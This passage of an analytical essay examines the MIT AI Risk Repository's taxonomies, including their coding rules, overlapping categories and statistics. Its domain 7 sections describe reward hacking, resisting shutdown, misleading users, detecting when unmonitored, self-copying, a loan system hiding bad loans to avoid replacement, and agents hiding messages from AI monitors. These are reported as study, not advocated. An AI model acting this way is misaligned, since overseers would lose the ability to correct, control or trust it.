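| 3 Misinformation | All | 47% | 5% |
| | 3.1 False or misleading information | 37% | 3% |
| | 3.2 Pollution of the information ecosystem and loss of consensus reality | 16% | 1% |
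| 4 Malicious actors and misuse | All | 73% | 16% |
| | 4.1 Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 51% | 6% |
| | 4.2 Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm | 60% | 5% |
| | 4.3 Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 37% | 5% |
| 5 Human-computer interaction | All | 52% | 7% |
| | 5.1 Overreliance and unsafe use | 33% | 4% |
| | 5.2 Loss of human agency and autonomy | 34% | 3% |
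| 6 Socioeconomic and environmental harms | All | 77% | 19% |
| | 6.1 Power centralisation and unfair distribution of benefits | 41% | 4% |
| | 6.2 Increased inequality and decline in employment quality | 44% | 4% |
| | 6.3 Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort | 32% | 2% |
| | 6.4 Competitive dynamics | 21% | 1% |
| | 6.5 Governance failure | 27% | 4% |
| | 6.6 Environmental harm | 38% | 4% |
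| 7 AI system safety, failures and limitations | All | 78% | 26% |
| | 7.1 AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values | 49% | 7% |
| | 7.2 AI possessing dangerous capabilities | 26% | 5% |
| | 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness | 56% | 8% |
| | 7.4 Lack of transparency or interpretability | 30% | 3% |
| | 7.5 AI welfare and rights | 3% | under 1% |
| | 7.6 Multi-agent risks | 7% | 3% |

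Some subdomains do not add up to their domain's total, because of rounding and because coders gave some entries a domain but no subdomain.

### What puts an entry in a domain

Domain 1 groups risks mainly by the harm, which is unfair treatment or exposure to offensive material. A speech recogniser that mostly mishears people with one accent belongs in subdomain 1.3, on unequal performance, whereas one that mishears everybody belongs in domain 7 as a lack of capability, though the engineering fault may be the same. People with the misheard accent may have to work harder to use the system, feel shut out or give up on it. The affected group can be very large. Weidinger and colleagues mention Javanese, a language with more than 80 million speakers for which nobody had made a systematic effort to build labelled training data.

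Domain 2 groups risks by what needs protection, which is either sensitive information or AI systems themselves. Subdomain 2.1 covers systems that obtain, leak or correctly infer sensitive information. A model can breach someone's privacy by inference without being given the private information, for instance by working out an illness from other data. Slattery and colleagues also count confidential company material as sensitive, citing Samsung employees who accidentally gave some to OpenAI while using ChatGPT for help with code. The domain contains both harms, such as that leak, and hazards, since subdomain 2.2 includes weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, whether or not anyone does.

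Domain 3 is about false information, but its main subdomain, 3.1, covers only systems that *inadvertently* produce or spread it. For example, a chatbot might misstate how to take a medicine, and a reader who believes it might hurt themselves or someone else. If a person had set out to deceive that reader, the entry would normally go to domain 4. This distinction depends on intent, which is also one of the three causal variables, so the two taxonomies overlap here.

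Domain 4 groups risks by actor. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's website summarises it as intentional misuse by "bad actors", though that term is a little harsh for the students in 4.3 who hand in AI-written essays. Lethal autonomous weapons, which can find and attack targets without a human operator, show that classifying by actor can be difficult. The first revision of the taxonomy put them in the new domain on system safety, but the second removed them from it, and they now come under 4.2. Slattery and colleagues concede that such weapons may malfunction and cause unintended harm, but they mostly attribute the risk to deliberate human decisions. An autonomous drone that attacks the wrong village could therefore belong in domain 4 because of who sent it, or in domain 7 (system safety) because it malfunctioned.

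Domain 5 classifies risks by the relationship between a person and a system. In one example for 5.1, a user in a mental health crisis turns to a chatbot for therapy because they have formed a connection with it, and the chatbot gives destructive advice. The risk is overreliance if an author emphasizes the user's trust, but it is close to misinformation if the author emphasizes the advice.

Domain 6 covers risks at the scale of a society or the natural world. Some are harms, such as pollution and lost livelihoods, but subdomain 6.4, competitive dynamics, is a social process. A company with close rivals may cut corners on safety and release a faulty system, and a state in an arms race may give weapons more autonomy than is wise. Competition makes other harms more likely, even when it harms no one directly, and most of those harms belong in other domains.

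The taxonomy has no obvious place for harms to animals. The database includes a framework by Coghlan and Parker on how AI harms animals, and coders placed everything they could classify from it under environmental harm (subdomain 6.6). The definition of that subdomain gives energy use, materials and carbon footprints as examples and does not mention animals.

Domain 7 sorts mostly by the AI system itself, including how it behaves, what it can do and how it fails.

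No single principle defines all seven domains. In their results section, Slattery and colleagues refer to "types of hazards and harms", which is more accurate than the word "effects" in their summary. But that phrase does not explain why misinformation and disinformation are in different domains. Both leave readers with false beliefs, and they differ in whether someone meant to mislead them.

The mixture is useful because people search for terms like "cyberattacks" and "misinformation." A scheme that sorted strictly by injury would scatter cyberattacks among deaths, financial losses and breaches of privacy, which would be tiresome for anyone who works on computer security. But the mixture also makes categories overlap. Slattery and colleagues observe that many earlier taxonomies put comprehensiveness ahead of mutual exclusivity, and their own Domain Taxonomy does the same.

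Slattery and colleagues suggest that companies use the 24 subdomains as a checklist when they review a design. Overlap between subdomains does little harm here, because a reviewer who meets the same danger twice only loses some time. It causes more trouble when someone counts the entries.

### One entry, one subdomain

Coders have to choose a single subdomain for each entry, even where the domains overlap. This choice can matter a lot, for example when an entry describes AI-generated disinformation.

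Suppose that a political party uses a language model to write thousands of fake local news stories before an election. Four authors could describe this in ways that lead a coder to four different subdomains:

| What the author emphasises | Likely subdomain |
|---|---|
| The party's campaign to sway voters | 4.1 Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale |
| Voters who no longer agree on basic facts | 3.2 Pollution of the information ecosystem and loss of consensus reality |
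| False stories from a model, with no sign that anyone wanted them | 3.1 False or misleading information |
| The model's ability to persuade people | 7.2 AI possessing dangerous capabilities |

If all the facts are known, 4.1 fits best because its definition mentions disinformation campaigns. But coders work from the author's text, which may mention the campaign, the confused voters and the persuasive model in one paragraph. Slattery and colleagues give no order of priority for such cases, so the coder has to judge which aspect is most relevant.

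The boundaries within a domain can be just as hard to draw. The long description of 4.1 includes phishing messages that imitate a loved one's voice, and that of 4.3 includes scammers who pose as a trusted contact to ask for money, so a single phone call could easily fit both.

An advantage of the rule is that each entry counts once and the domain percentages add up to 100, but it also affects how common some risks appear. Slattery and colleagues report that misinformation is the least common domain, with 5% of entries. It ranks last partly because the taxonomy puts deliberate falsehoods in domain 4, where subdomain 4.1 holds another 6% (though some of those entries concern surveillance or censorship). A reader who wants everything on false information has to search both domains. An optional second label would make this easier, and analysts could still use the first label for totals.

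### What the percentages count

A risk's share of documents depends on how many authors mention it, while its share of entries also depends on how finely they divide it. The two measures can therefore rank risks differently. Toxic content (1.2) accounts for 8% of entries, while cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm (4.2) account for 5%. But 60% of documents mention cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm, and only 33% mention toxic content.

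Documents that cover toxic content contribute an average of about five entries each on it, compared with under two for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. Several of the documents on toxic content describe safety tests for chatbots, and people who write such tests probably need a separate heading for each kind of output they want to check. Entries on multi-agent risks are even more concentrated, with all of them coming from five documents, at roughly nine each.

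The share of documents that mention a domain is biased toward broad domains, which are easier to mention than narrow ones. Domain 6 has six subdomains, ranging from job losses to carbon emissions, so an author has more ways to touch on it than on domain 3, which has only two. Slattery and colleagues call domain 6 the most common, with 77% of documents, but their table gives 78% for domain 7. The difference is about one document, so a slightly different set of subdomains could reverse it.

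The median framework has entries in 8 of the 24 subdomains, and the range is from 1 to 20. Thirteen frameworks cover all seven domains. The framework with the widest coverage is a catalogue of risk sources that Gipiškis and colleagues compiled to support technical standards for general-purpose AI.

Slattery and colleagues warn that this partial coverage could leave significant gaps in risk assessment. The warning is fair for a company that uses one framework as its checklist. However, the team built the 24 subdomains by pooling dozens of frameworks, so any single framework is unlikely to cover them all. Some frameworks, such as the one on animals, are also narrow by design.

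The single-category rule lowers the coverage figures further, because a risk that a framework discusses under another heading isn't counted. For example, Weidinger and colleagues' 2022 taxonomy is counted as not covering subdomain 3.2, on the loss of a shared reality. Yet in their section on misinformation, they warn that false information from language models could increase distrust and "undermine society's shared epistemology", meaning a society's common ways of deciding what is true.

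## The domain of AI system safety, failures and limitations

The team created Domain 7 for entries that did not fit Weidinger and colleagues' taxonomy. It is now the largest of the seven domains, with 26% of the classified entries. Its subdomains cover very different risks, including AI systems that secretly work against their developers, systems that fail on unfamiliar data, and the possibility that people might mistreat systems that can suffer.

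### Conflicting goals and dangerous capabilities

Subdomain 7.1, with 7% of entries, covers AI systems that act against ethical standards or against what people want, particularly the people who design or use them. Researchers call such systems *misaligned*.

Slattery and colleagues list several ways a system could come to pursue the wrong goal. Developers train many systems by rewarding them with points for good results. In *reward hacking*, the system finds a way to earn points without doing the job. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no dirt, for example, might cover its camera. In *reward tampering*, the system interferes with the scoring. In *goal misgeneralisation*, the system learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but differs from it in other situations. In *goal drift*, the system's goal changes over time.

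A wrong goal can do more damage in a more capable system. Money, energy and computing power help with almost any goal, so a system could seek them without valuing power for its own sake. It could also resist being switched off, because it could not pursue its goal while off. Slattery and colleagues describe how a system could recognise when nobody is monitoring it, mislead its users about what it is doing, and persuade someone to give it resources. It could then use those resources to improve and copy itself, which would make it harder to shut down.

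Their full description concerns systems that rival or surpass human intelligence, but the short definition doesn't require this, so it covers both the robot with the covered camera and an AI takeover. The 7% figure therefore can't show how many authors worry about catastrophe rather than everyday faults in training.

Subdomain 7.2, with 5% of entries, covers abilities that increase the potential for mass harm, such as deception, persuasion, political strategy, hacking and weapons development. It also includes *situational awareness*, which is a system's grasp of its own circumstances, including whether it is being tested or used for real, and *self-proliferation*, which is the ability to escape confinement, earn money, obtain server space and copy itself there. Much of this list follows a 2023 paper by Shevlane and colleagues on testing models for extreme risks.

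An AI system can gain a dangerous ability in four ways. Developers may build it in deliberately, or it may emerge unexpectedly during training. The system may pick it up from its surroundings, for instance by using tools, or a user may supply it. A model with little hacking skill might become dangerous once someone connects it to software that scans networks for weaknesses, so testing the model alone could miss the problem. Slattery and colleagues expect the worst cases to come from combinations of abilities.

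### One ability in several subdomains

Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the dangerous capabilities subdomain (7.2) overlaps with two others. For example, a model might be able to find unknown weaknesses in the software that runs a power grid. If a source describes terrorists using the model to cause a blackout, the entry belongs under cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm (4.2). If the model attacks the grid to stop engineers from shutting it down, the entry belongs under conflicting goals (7.1). If the source reports only that the model can find such weaknesses, the entry belongs in 7.2.

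The short definition of 7.2 also includes harm from a failure in the system. Suppose the model accidentally knocked out the grid while a company was using it to check for weaknesses. Nobody wanted the blackout, and the model had no hostile goal, so a coder might choose lack of capability or robustness (7.3). The model's ability to find weaknesses is the same in all four cases.

Subdomain 7.2 is therefore more a component of the other subdomains than an alternative to them. An author who warns that AI will help terrorists build weapons must assume that some model is able to help. Because coders choose one subdomain per entry, they normally count that warning under 4.2 and not 7.2. The 5% figure is a reasonable measure of the share of entries that emphasise dangerous capabilities, but it understates how often authors assume them.

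The overlap that the paper describes also has a gap. Slattery and colleagues note that "legitimate" users, such as armies and intelligence agencies, could direct a dangerous capability too, and they refer readers to domain 4 for this, although that domain is about malicious actors and misuse. An army that lawfully uses AI to attack an enemy's network fits the wording of 4.2 but not the domain's name.

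The team also describes the relationship between 7.1 and 7.2 in two conflicting ways. Slattery and colleagues write that misaligned behaviours "may result in AI using dangerous capabilities", but the MIT AI Risk Initiative's website has "may result from" instead. The first version makes more sense, because an ability to deceive doesn't give a system any reason to deceive. The difference is probably an editing slip, but a coder who followed the website could more easily put an entry about deceptive ability in 7.1.

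Of the 19 documents with an entry on dangerous capabilities, 17 (89%) also have one on conflicting goals, compared with 49% of all documents. Thirteen (68%) have one on cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, compared with 60% of all documents. Documents that list dangerous capabilities are thus much more likely than documents overall to discuss misaligned AI, but hardly more likely to discuss attacks and weapons. This is some support for putting 7.2 beside 7.1 rather than in domain 4, although the sample is small.

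### Where loss of control belongs

Many writers on AI risk use "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The Domain Taxonomy has no subdomain with that name, but it covers parts of the idea under conflicting goals (7.1), dangerous capabilities (7.2) and, outside domain 7, loss of human agency and autonomy (5.2).

A source could use "loss of control" to describe risks in subdomains 5.2, 7.1 or 7.2. Suppose a bank lets an AI system approve loans, and its managers gradually stop checking the decisions because checking is slow and rival banks have stopped too. Subdomain 5.2 covers this handing over of control. If the system later hides bad loans so that nobody will replace it, it is keeping control against its owners' wishes, which falls under 7.1. Its ability to hide them falls under 7.2.

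Chin's *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), one of the newer frameworks, distinguishes sudden from gradual loss of control. Its other four risks are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, environmental risk and geopolitical risk, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's announcement of the December 2025 edition. Coders placed Chin's entries in only five subdomains. Weapons and cyberattacks both fit 4.2, environmental risk fits 6.6, and geopolitical risk fits competitive dynamics (6.4). The remaining subdomains are 7.1 and 5.2, so the coders most likely put sudden loss of control in 7.1 and gradual loss of control in 5.2. That would place the two in different domains, although Chin presents them side by side.

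The split is defensible because the remedies differ. Better training might stop a system from resisting its owners, but it would do little about managers who no longer check its work. However, the split makes it harder to study loss of control as a whole. Another framework added in December 2025, by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, treats loss of control as one of four major types of risk, alongside misuse, accidents and systemic risks. To compare it with Chin's, a reader would have to search at least three subdomains and discard many entries on other matters. Adding the three percentages together would not show how common the concern is either, because 5.2 also includes people who let an app make minor decisions for them, such as what to have for dinner.

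Slattery and colleagues go further in discussing 7.2, where they mention a scenario in which possessing dangerous capabilities is enough by itself for loss of control. Taken literally, this seems too strong, because a system that could escape would stay where it was if it had no goal that led it to escape, no user who wanted it to and no fault that made it do so. A weaker version is more plausible. Once a system can evade every safeguard, people depend on its continued good behaviour and can no longer enforce it. In that sense they have lost control, even if the system never escapes.

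The two documents they cite for this claim show how hard it is to separate 7.1 from 7.2. A review of the risks of artificial general intelligence by McLean and colleagues and an overview of catastrophic AI risks by Hendrycks and colleagues both have entries in 7.1, but neither has one in 7.2.

### Systems that fail and systems that nobody can explain

Subdomain 7.3, lack of capability or robustness, is about deficiencies. It is the largest subdomain in domain 7 by both measures, with 8% of entries and 56% of documents. Slattery and colleagues describe four situations in which a system may fail to do what people built it for:

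- It lacks a skill that the task requires. A system that decides which patients a hospital treats first might be efficient but unable to take fairness into account.
- It meets conditions that differ from its training. A self-driving car trained in a sunny city might perform badly in snow.
- Small or unusual changes to its input upset it. These may come from a faulty sensor, or from an attacker who designed them to cause an error.
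- Its designers made a mistake, such as leaving in a bug or omitting a safeguard.

Several of these situations overlap with other subdomains. An attacker's altered input could equally belong under security vulnerabilities (2.2). The first situation also covers systems whose moral reasoning does not match human values, which is close to the definition of 7.1. In principle, a 7.3 system fails at its task while a 7.1 system succeeds at the wrong one, but it can be very hard to tell from a paragraph which an author means. The fourth situation is also broader than the word "failure" suggests, because the harms that Slattery and colleagues link to it include addictive products, which may be working exactly as their makers intended.

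Subdomains 7.2 and 7.3 cover opposite problems, too much ability and too little. A developer who makes a model better at chemistry reduces the risk that it will give a student a wrong answer, but may also make it more useful to someone who wants to produce a nerve agent. Because the two subdomains are in the same domain, a reader who looks up one is likely to notice the other. But a change in the domain's total can't show whether authors think AI systems are too capable or not capable enough.

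Subdomain 7.4, lack of transparency or interpretability, holds 3% of entries and covers technical and commercial obstacles to knowing how AI systems work. Even experts find it difficult to interpret models based on deep learning, a method that adjusts very large numbers of internal values to fit examples, and the training data are too extensive for anyone to trace how each example affected the result. Companies may also keep their algorithms, data and methods secret. The two kinds of obstacle need different treatment, since research may make a model easier to understand, while a law could make a company disclose what it already knows.

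The consequences of opacity depend on who can't see how the system works. A doctor who can't see why a system recommended a treatment may ignore good advice or fail to notice a mistake. An auditor may be unable to check the system for bias or reproduce its results. After an accident, it may be impossible to establish who was at fault, which some authors call a "responsibility gap". Opacity seldom hurts anyone directly and would by itself mainly cause distrust, but it stops people from finding and correcting the faults that do harm.

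### Wrongs done to AI systems

Subdomain 7.5, AI welfare and rights, covers possible harm to AI systems, whereas nearly all of the taxonomy treats AI as a source of danger or a tool for causing it. Slattery and colleagues write that a sufficiently complex system might develop experiences, particularly pleasure and pain. If it did, it might deserve moral consideration and some of the protections that people now give to humans, animals and the environment. People could then wrong it by treating it as an object, either knowingly or without realising that it could feel. Slattery and colleagues expect that it will become harder to judge whether a system can feel as the technology advances.

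The description leaves out the opposite mistake of granting rights to a system that feels nothing. That could also cause harm, for instance by preventing an operator from switching off a dangerous system.

The subdomain appears in only two documents, Meek et al. (2016) and Uuk et al. (2025). Together they probably supply three entries, which is too few to support any conclusion about the literature on the subject.

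The placement of AI welfare in this domain is also awkward, because a system could suffer while working perfectly, without having failed or reached a limitation. The taxonomy's categories mainly describe dangers to people and societies, so there is no obvious place for possible harm to AI systems or animals.

### Risks from several systems together

In April 2025, the team added subdomain 7.6, which covers dangers from interacting AI agents. Agents are AI systems that act with some independence, such as one that books travel or trades shares. Hammond and colleagues (2025) had published a detailed taxonomy of these dangers in February, in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation. The foundation's *New Report* (2025) argues that AI safety research needs to look beyond single systems.

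Hammond and colleagues identify three ways in which a group of agents can fail, according to what the agents want:

- *Miscoordination* occurs when agents share a goal but do not cooperate well enough to achieve it. In one of their examples, driving models learned different conventions, from the United States and India, for giving way to emergency vehicles. When the models shared a road, they blocked traffic in 77.5% of scenarios, although they all wanted to clear a path.
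- *Conflict* occurs when agents have different goals and compete in harmful ways. They might exhaust a shared resource, for instance, or escalate a military dispute.
- *Collusion* occurs when agents cooperate and people do not want them to. Pricing systems owned by rival shops might learn to keep prices high because that earns the most money.

They also list seven risk factors that can contribute to these failures. Information asymmetries and commitment problems concern what the agents know and whether they can trust one another. Other factors concern the structure of the group. Network effects can spread a small error from one system to many. Destabilising dynamics include feedback loops in which agents keep reacting to each other. Selection pressures make bad behaviour more common by rewarding it. Emergent agency occurs when a group acquires abilities or goals that no member has. The seventh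 factor, multi-agent security, covers weaknesses that attackers can exploit only because the agents are connected.

The case for a separate subdomain is that agents that are safe individually may still fail when they interact. Each driving model would give way correctly when tested alone, and the fault would appear only when the models met. None of the other five subdomains describes this well. Hammond and colleagues' report very likely prompted the addition, because the short definition of 7.6 mentions conflict, collusion, selection pressures, security weaknesses and a lack of shared information and trust, all of which correspond to the report's categories. Slattery and colleagues leave miscoordination out of the short definition but include it in the longer one.

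Loss of control could also be classified under the subdomain that covers collusion. Slattery and colleagues cite an experiment in which language models exchanged messages hidden inside ordinary text, and equally capable systems overseeing them did not notice. Using one AI system to supervise another would be much less effective if the two could communicate secretly.

Five documents supply the roughly 50 entries in subdomain 7.6 (3% of the total), and a large share of those entries probably comes from Hammond and colleagues' report. The report has ten main headings with several instances under each, so it would supply 40 entries if coders recorded every heading and three instances of each. Coders put all of its classified entries in 7.6, whereas the other four documents are broad surveys, each with entries in 9 to 20 subdomains.

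Figures from successive editions support this explanation. In April 2025, multi-agent risks already made up 3% of entries, and only three documents mentioned them: Hammond and colleagues' report and surveys by Uuk and by Gipiškis. The next edition added two more documents that mention them, and the share stayed at 3%. Without the report's estimated 40 entries, multi-agent risks would fall to under 1% of the database, and domain 7 would fall to about 24% but remain the largest domain. A count of the report's rows in the public spreadsheet could replace the estimate of 40.

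None of the 56 frameworks from the first two editions has an entry in subdomain 7.6, multi-agent risks. They may contain nothing on the subject, since AI agents were less common when they were written. Or some of their entries about interacting systems may still be classified elsewhere, because the subdomain did not exist when coders first classified those frameworks. The entry count may therefore overstate how much attention authors have given to these risks, while the document count may understate it.

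### Why these six share a heading

The MIT AI Risk Initiative summarises domain 7 as risks from systems that "fail to operate safely, pursue misaligned goals, lack robustness, or possess dangerous capabilities". This summary names the subjects of the first three subdomains but omits transparency, welfare and interaction between systems. It still suggests the best available reason for grouping these risks under one heading, which is that they start from the AI system itself. Other domains start mainly from a kind of harm, a person who misuses AI, the relationship between user and machine, or society. A developer could investigate much of domain 7 before knowing who will use a system or for what.

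The reason fits some subdomains better than others:

| Subdomain | What it describes | How far it depends on the system itself |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1 Conflicting goals | A behaviour | Largely, though people's goals decide what counts as a conflict |
| 7.2 Dangerous capabilities | An ability | Largely, though users and tools can add to it |
| 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness | A deficiency | Partly, since a system is deficient only for a particular task |
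| 7.4 Lack of transparency | An obstacle to knowledge | Partly, since companies also keep secrets |
| 7.5 AI welfare and rights | A possible wrong done to the AI | Its capacity to suffer does, but its treatment depends on people |
| 7.6 Multi-agent risks | A property of interacting systems | Little, since each system may be safe alone |

The heading fits the first three subdomains reasonably well, and they contain most of domain 7's entries. The last two are there mostly because no other domain suits them better. AI welfare could move to its own domain with almost no effect on the statistics, but a domain with three entries would look odd, and the subject is at least easy to find where it is.

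Conflicting goals and dangerous capabilities together account for only about 12% of entries, less than the 16% in the domain on malicious actors. These two subdomains are the closest to what "AI safety" often refers to, the danger of losing control of powerful systems, so treating the domain's 26% as a measure of concern in the literature about that danger would overstate it. Of the 56 documents with an entry in domain 7, 19 have none in either subdomain. Most of those 19 are in the domain because they discuss systems that do not work well enough or that nobody can explain.

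## What appears when the two taxonomies are crossed

Crossing the two taxonomies means counting how many entries in each subdomain fall under each causal label. These counts show who or what causes a subdomain's risks and whether the harm is intended, which the subdomain's size does not show. Authors attribute some risks to the same cause nearly every time, but they attribute others to people in some documents and to AI in others.

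### A grid of 648 cells

An entry that gives enough detail receives four labels:

(entity, intent, timing, subdomain)

Crossing the 27 causal combinations with the 24 subdomains gives a grid of 648 cells. One cell, for example, covers fraud that a human commits intentionally after deployment. Coders could classify only 1,480 entries by cause, so the average cell holds at most 2.3 entries, too few to compare one cell with another.

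Slattery and colleagues publish two smaller tables. The first crosses the subdomains with entity, intent and timing separately. The second crosses them with entity and intent together and omits timing, which gives 24 × 9 = 216 cells. They offer the second table only as a preliminary demonstration of what the database can do.

Of the 216 cells, 49 are blank. These cells have no entries at all, because even in the largest subdomain a single entry would be nearly 1% and would appear in the table. Each blank cell covers three timings, so at least 147 of the 648 cells are empty when timings are counted separately.

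Both tables give percentages of a row. In the row for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm (4.2), 75% of entries describe a human acting intentionally. It does not follow that 75% of the entries on intentional human action concern cyberattacks or weapons. Turning the percentage around takes Bayes' rule:

P(subdomain | cause) = P(cause | subdomain) × P(subdomain) / P(cause)

About 70% of the entries in which an AI system intentionally causes a risk fall in two subdomains, conflicting goals (7.1) and dangerous capabilities (7.2). Such entries make up 51% of 7.1, which holds 7% of the database, and 67% of 7.2, which holds 5%. The two subdomains therefore contribute about 3.6% and 3.4% of all entries, and the same calculation across all 24 subdomains gives a total of roughly 10%.

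Intentional harm by humans is more scattered. Domain 4, on malicious actors, supplies only a little over half of it. Another fifth or so comes from subdomain 2.2, on security vulnerabilities and attacks, because people who poison training data or trick a chatbot into unsafe answers are malicious too. Anyone who browsed domain 4 alone for deliberate human harm would miss nearly half the entries. (These estimates use rounded percentages, so they could be off by a few points.)

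### Causes that are nearly fixed and causes that vary

In this table, each group of three figures adds up to about 100%.

| Subdomain | Human / AI / other | Intentional / unintentional / other | Pre- / post-deployment / other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 Cyberattacks and weapons | 76 / 14 / 10 | 85 / 3 / 13 | 3 / 89 / 9 |
| 4.3 Fraud and scams | 81 / 6 / 13 | 82 / 1 / 17 | 0 / 94 / 6 |
| 5.2 Loss of agency | 26 / 24 / 50 | 13 / 39 / 48 | 0 / 67 / 33 |
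| 6.1 Power centralisation | 69 / 6 / 25 | 35 / 33 / 31 | 4 / 49 / 47 |

Of the entries on fraud, 77% are coded as both human and intentional, largely because placing an entry under "malicious actors and misuse" nearly determines who acted and whether they meant to. The causal labels are most useful here for finding exceptions, such as the 14% of entries on cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm that are coded with AI as the cause.

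In the subdomain on loss of agency, by contrast, a reader can infer almost nothing about the cause from the domain label. The entries are split about evenly between humans and AI, and half of them are classified as "Other".

Power centralisation risks are fairly clearly attributed to one type of entity, but no level of intent clearly predominates. Slattery and colleagues describe these risks as most commonly intentional, but the percentages fit a total of 51 entries, split 18, 17 and 16 across the three levels of intent, so relabelling one entry could change which level comes first. Every intentional entry has a human cause, and every entry with an AI cause is unintentional. A company may set out to dominate a market, whereas AI systems in these sources concentrate power only as a side effect.

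### How much the causal labels add

Entropy, a measure from information theory, can express this difference as a number. It measures how uncertain a label is before anyone looks it up:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of entries at level i, and the result is in bits. If every entry had the same label, the entropy would be 0. With three levels, the maximum is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, which occurs when each level has a third of the entries. The entropy figures are new calculations from the rounded percentages in Slattery and colleagues, who do not use the measure.

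For entity in the two contrasting subdomains:

- Fraud (4.3): 0.81 × 0.304 + 0.06 × 4.059 + 0.13 × 2.943 ≈ 0.87 bits
- Loss of agency (5.2): 0.26 × 1.943 + 0.24 × 2.059 + 0.50 × 1 ≈ 1.50 bits

Of the entries on fraud, 81% are labeled "human", so looking up the label for a particular entry adds little information. For loss of agency, the most common label is "Other", which applies to only half of the entries.

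The contrast between fraud and loss of agency remains without the "Other" label, which mixes several things. With only the human and AI labels, the maximum entropy is 1 bit, and entropy is 0.36 for fraud and almost exactly 1 for loss of agency.

The same calculation across the whole database gives entity an entropy of about 1.52 bits. The average within subdomains, weighted by their size, is about 1.14 bits, so knowing an entry's subdomain removes only about a quarter of the uncertainty about its entity. The reduction is slightly more than a quarter for intent and about a sixth for timing. This is the best numerical argument for having two taxonomies, because most of the information in the causal labels is not already in the domain labels.

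However, entropy doesn't distinguish information from error, so labels assigned at random would also score very high. No test has measured how consistently people apply these labels. At least one row looks inconsistent, because 9% of the entries in subdomain 3.1 are labeled "intentional" even though its definition covers only *inadvertent* falsehoods. Some of those entries may describe systems that mislead users in pursuit of a goal, but that would still conflict with the definition.

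Percentages are also unstable in rows with few entries. Those for subdomain 3.2 (loss of a shared reality) are consistent with a total of 22 entries, and those for subdomain 1.3 (unequal performance) with 17. Changing one entry's label would shift the percentages in either row by about five points.

### Conflicting goals, dangerous capabilities and failures

The three largest subdomains of domain 7 all have AI as their main cause.

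| Subdomain | Human / AI / other | Intentional / unintentional / other | Pre- / post-deployment / other | Entropy of entity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1 Conflicting goals | 8 / 74 / 18 | 52 / 14 / 34 | 18 / 33 / 48 | 1.06 bits |
| 7.2 Dangerous capabilities | 7 / 90 / 3 | 70 / 14 / 16 | 10 / 45 / 45 | 0.56 bits |
| 7.3 Failures from lack of capability | 18 / 66 / 16 | 5 / 72 / 23 | 22 / 52 / 26 | 1.26 bits |

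Intent separates the conflicting goals subdomain from the failures subdomain very well. Among entries in these two subdomains, those labeled AI and intentional fall under conflicting goals by about 15 to 1, while those labeled AI and unintentional fall under failures by about 9 to 1. This matches the subdomains' definitions, but the match is weaker evidence than it looks because one coder normally chose both the intent label and the subdomain after reading the same passage.

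The causal labels separate conflicting goals from dangerous capabilities much less clearly. Both rows are mostly labelled AI and intentional, and both have nearly half their entries under "Other" for timing. The most likely reason is that the two were once a single subdomain. Slattery and colleagues split it because it included both what AI systems do and what they are able to do, and none of the three causal variables records that difference.

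The dangerous capabilities subdomain has the lowest entropy for entity of all 24, so its sources agree more about which entity causes the risk than sources on fraud do. The 70% for intent is strange, though, because the subdomain covers abilities, which may not be something that anyone or anything can intend.

### Contested, complex or too broad

Slattery and colleagues suggest that some rows may lack a typical cause because authors disagree about these risks or because the risks are more complex than others. Their examples are privacy (2.1), overreliance (5.1), loss of agency (5.2) and governance failure (6.5). They do not consider a third possibility, that the category is so broad that it covers several different risks, each with a fairly clear cause.

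If a risk is complex, a single entry should tend to describe several causes at once, and coders would mark it "Other". If authors disagree about the cause, the entries would be split between human and AI. An overly broad category would also split them, and the percentages alone are not enough to distinguish it from disagreement, so someone has to check whether the entries describe the same events.

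The definitions suggest that the breadth of the subdomains explains much of the variation. Subdomain 5.2 covers both people who delegate important decisions to AI and AI systems whose decisions reduce human control. Two authors with the same views could have their risks placed in different columns if one wrote about managers who stop checking a system's work and the other wrote about a system that overrides managers.

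The split among privacy entries can also be explained without assuming any disagreement. The detailed description of subdomain 2.1 divides violations into accidental ones, such as a model repeating medical records from its training data, and intentional ones, such as a person writing prompts to extract them. The two largest groups with a clear cause and intent fit this division, with 42% of entries coded as AI and unintentional and 12% as human and intentional.

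The complexity explanation fits governance failure better. Lawmakers move slowly, companies know more than regulators, and AI decisions are hard enough to trace that courts may not know whom to hold liable. These causes reinforce each other, so an author could reasonably emphasise any of them. Overreliance falls in between. Its largest group, at 38%, is human and unintentional, which fits users who trust a system too much, but its definition also includes people who exploit that trust.

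A simple test would be to split a subdomain and recalculate the entropy. The loss of agency row has 46 entries, of which 12 are human, 11 AI and 23 "Other". Someone could sort these into delegation by people and decisions by systems in an afternoon. If entropy fell sharply within each group, the category was too broad, whereas entropy that stayed high would support the authors' reading.

Experts may also disagree about a risk whose row shows little spread. For example, they may disagree strongly about how much AI helps people who want to build weapons, but all of them would still describe the weapon-maker as human and the act as intentional.

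### A biased hiring system

Suppose a source states that "a system trained on a company's past hiring decisions gives lower scores to women". A coder must make four choices.

1. **Subdomain.** Discriminatory hiring is one of the examples in the description of unfair discrimination (1.1), so the entry belongs there. Unequal performance (1.3) would fit better if the source complained that the system misreads women's applications more often, rather than that it marks them down.
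2. **Entity.** The system gives the scores, so the label is AI. If the source had written that engineers trained the system on biased records, the label would be human. An early draft of the Causal Taxonomy even used "AI is trained with incomplete data" as an example of a cause *outside* the AI system.
3. **Intent.** Nothing suggests that anyone expected the result, so the label is unintentional. The choice becomes doubtful if the company noticed the lower scores in testing and released the system anyway. The outcome was then expected, though perhaps nobody wanted it.
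4. **Timing.** Women lose jobs when the company uses the system, so the label is post-deployment. A source that dwelt on how bias enters during training would be pre-deployment.

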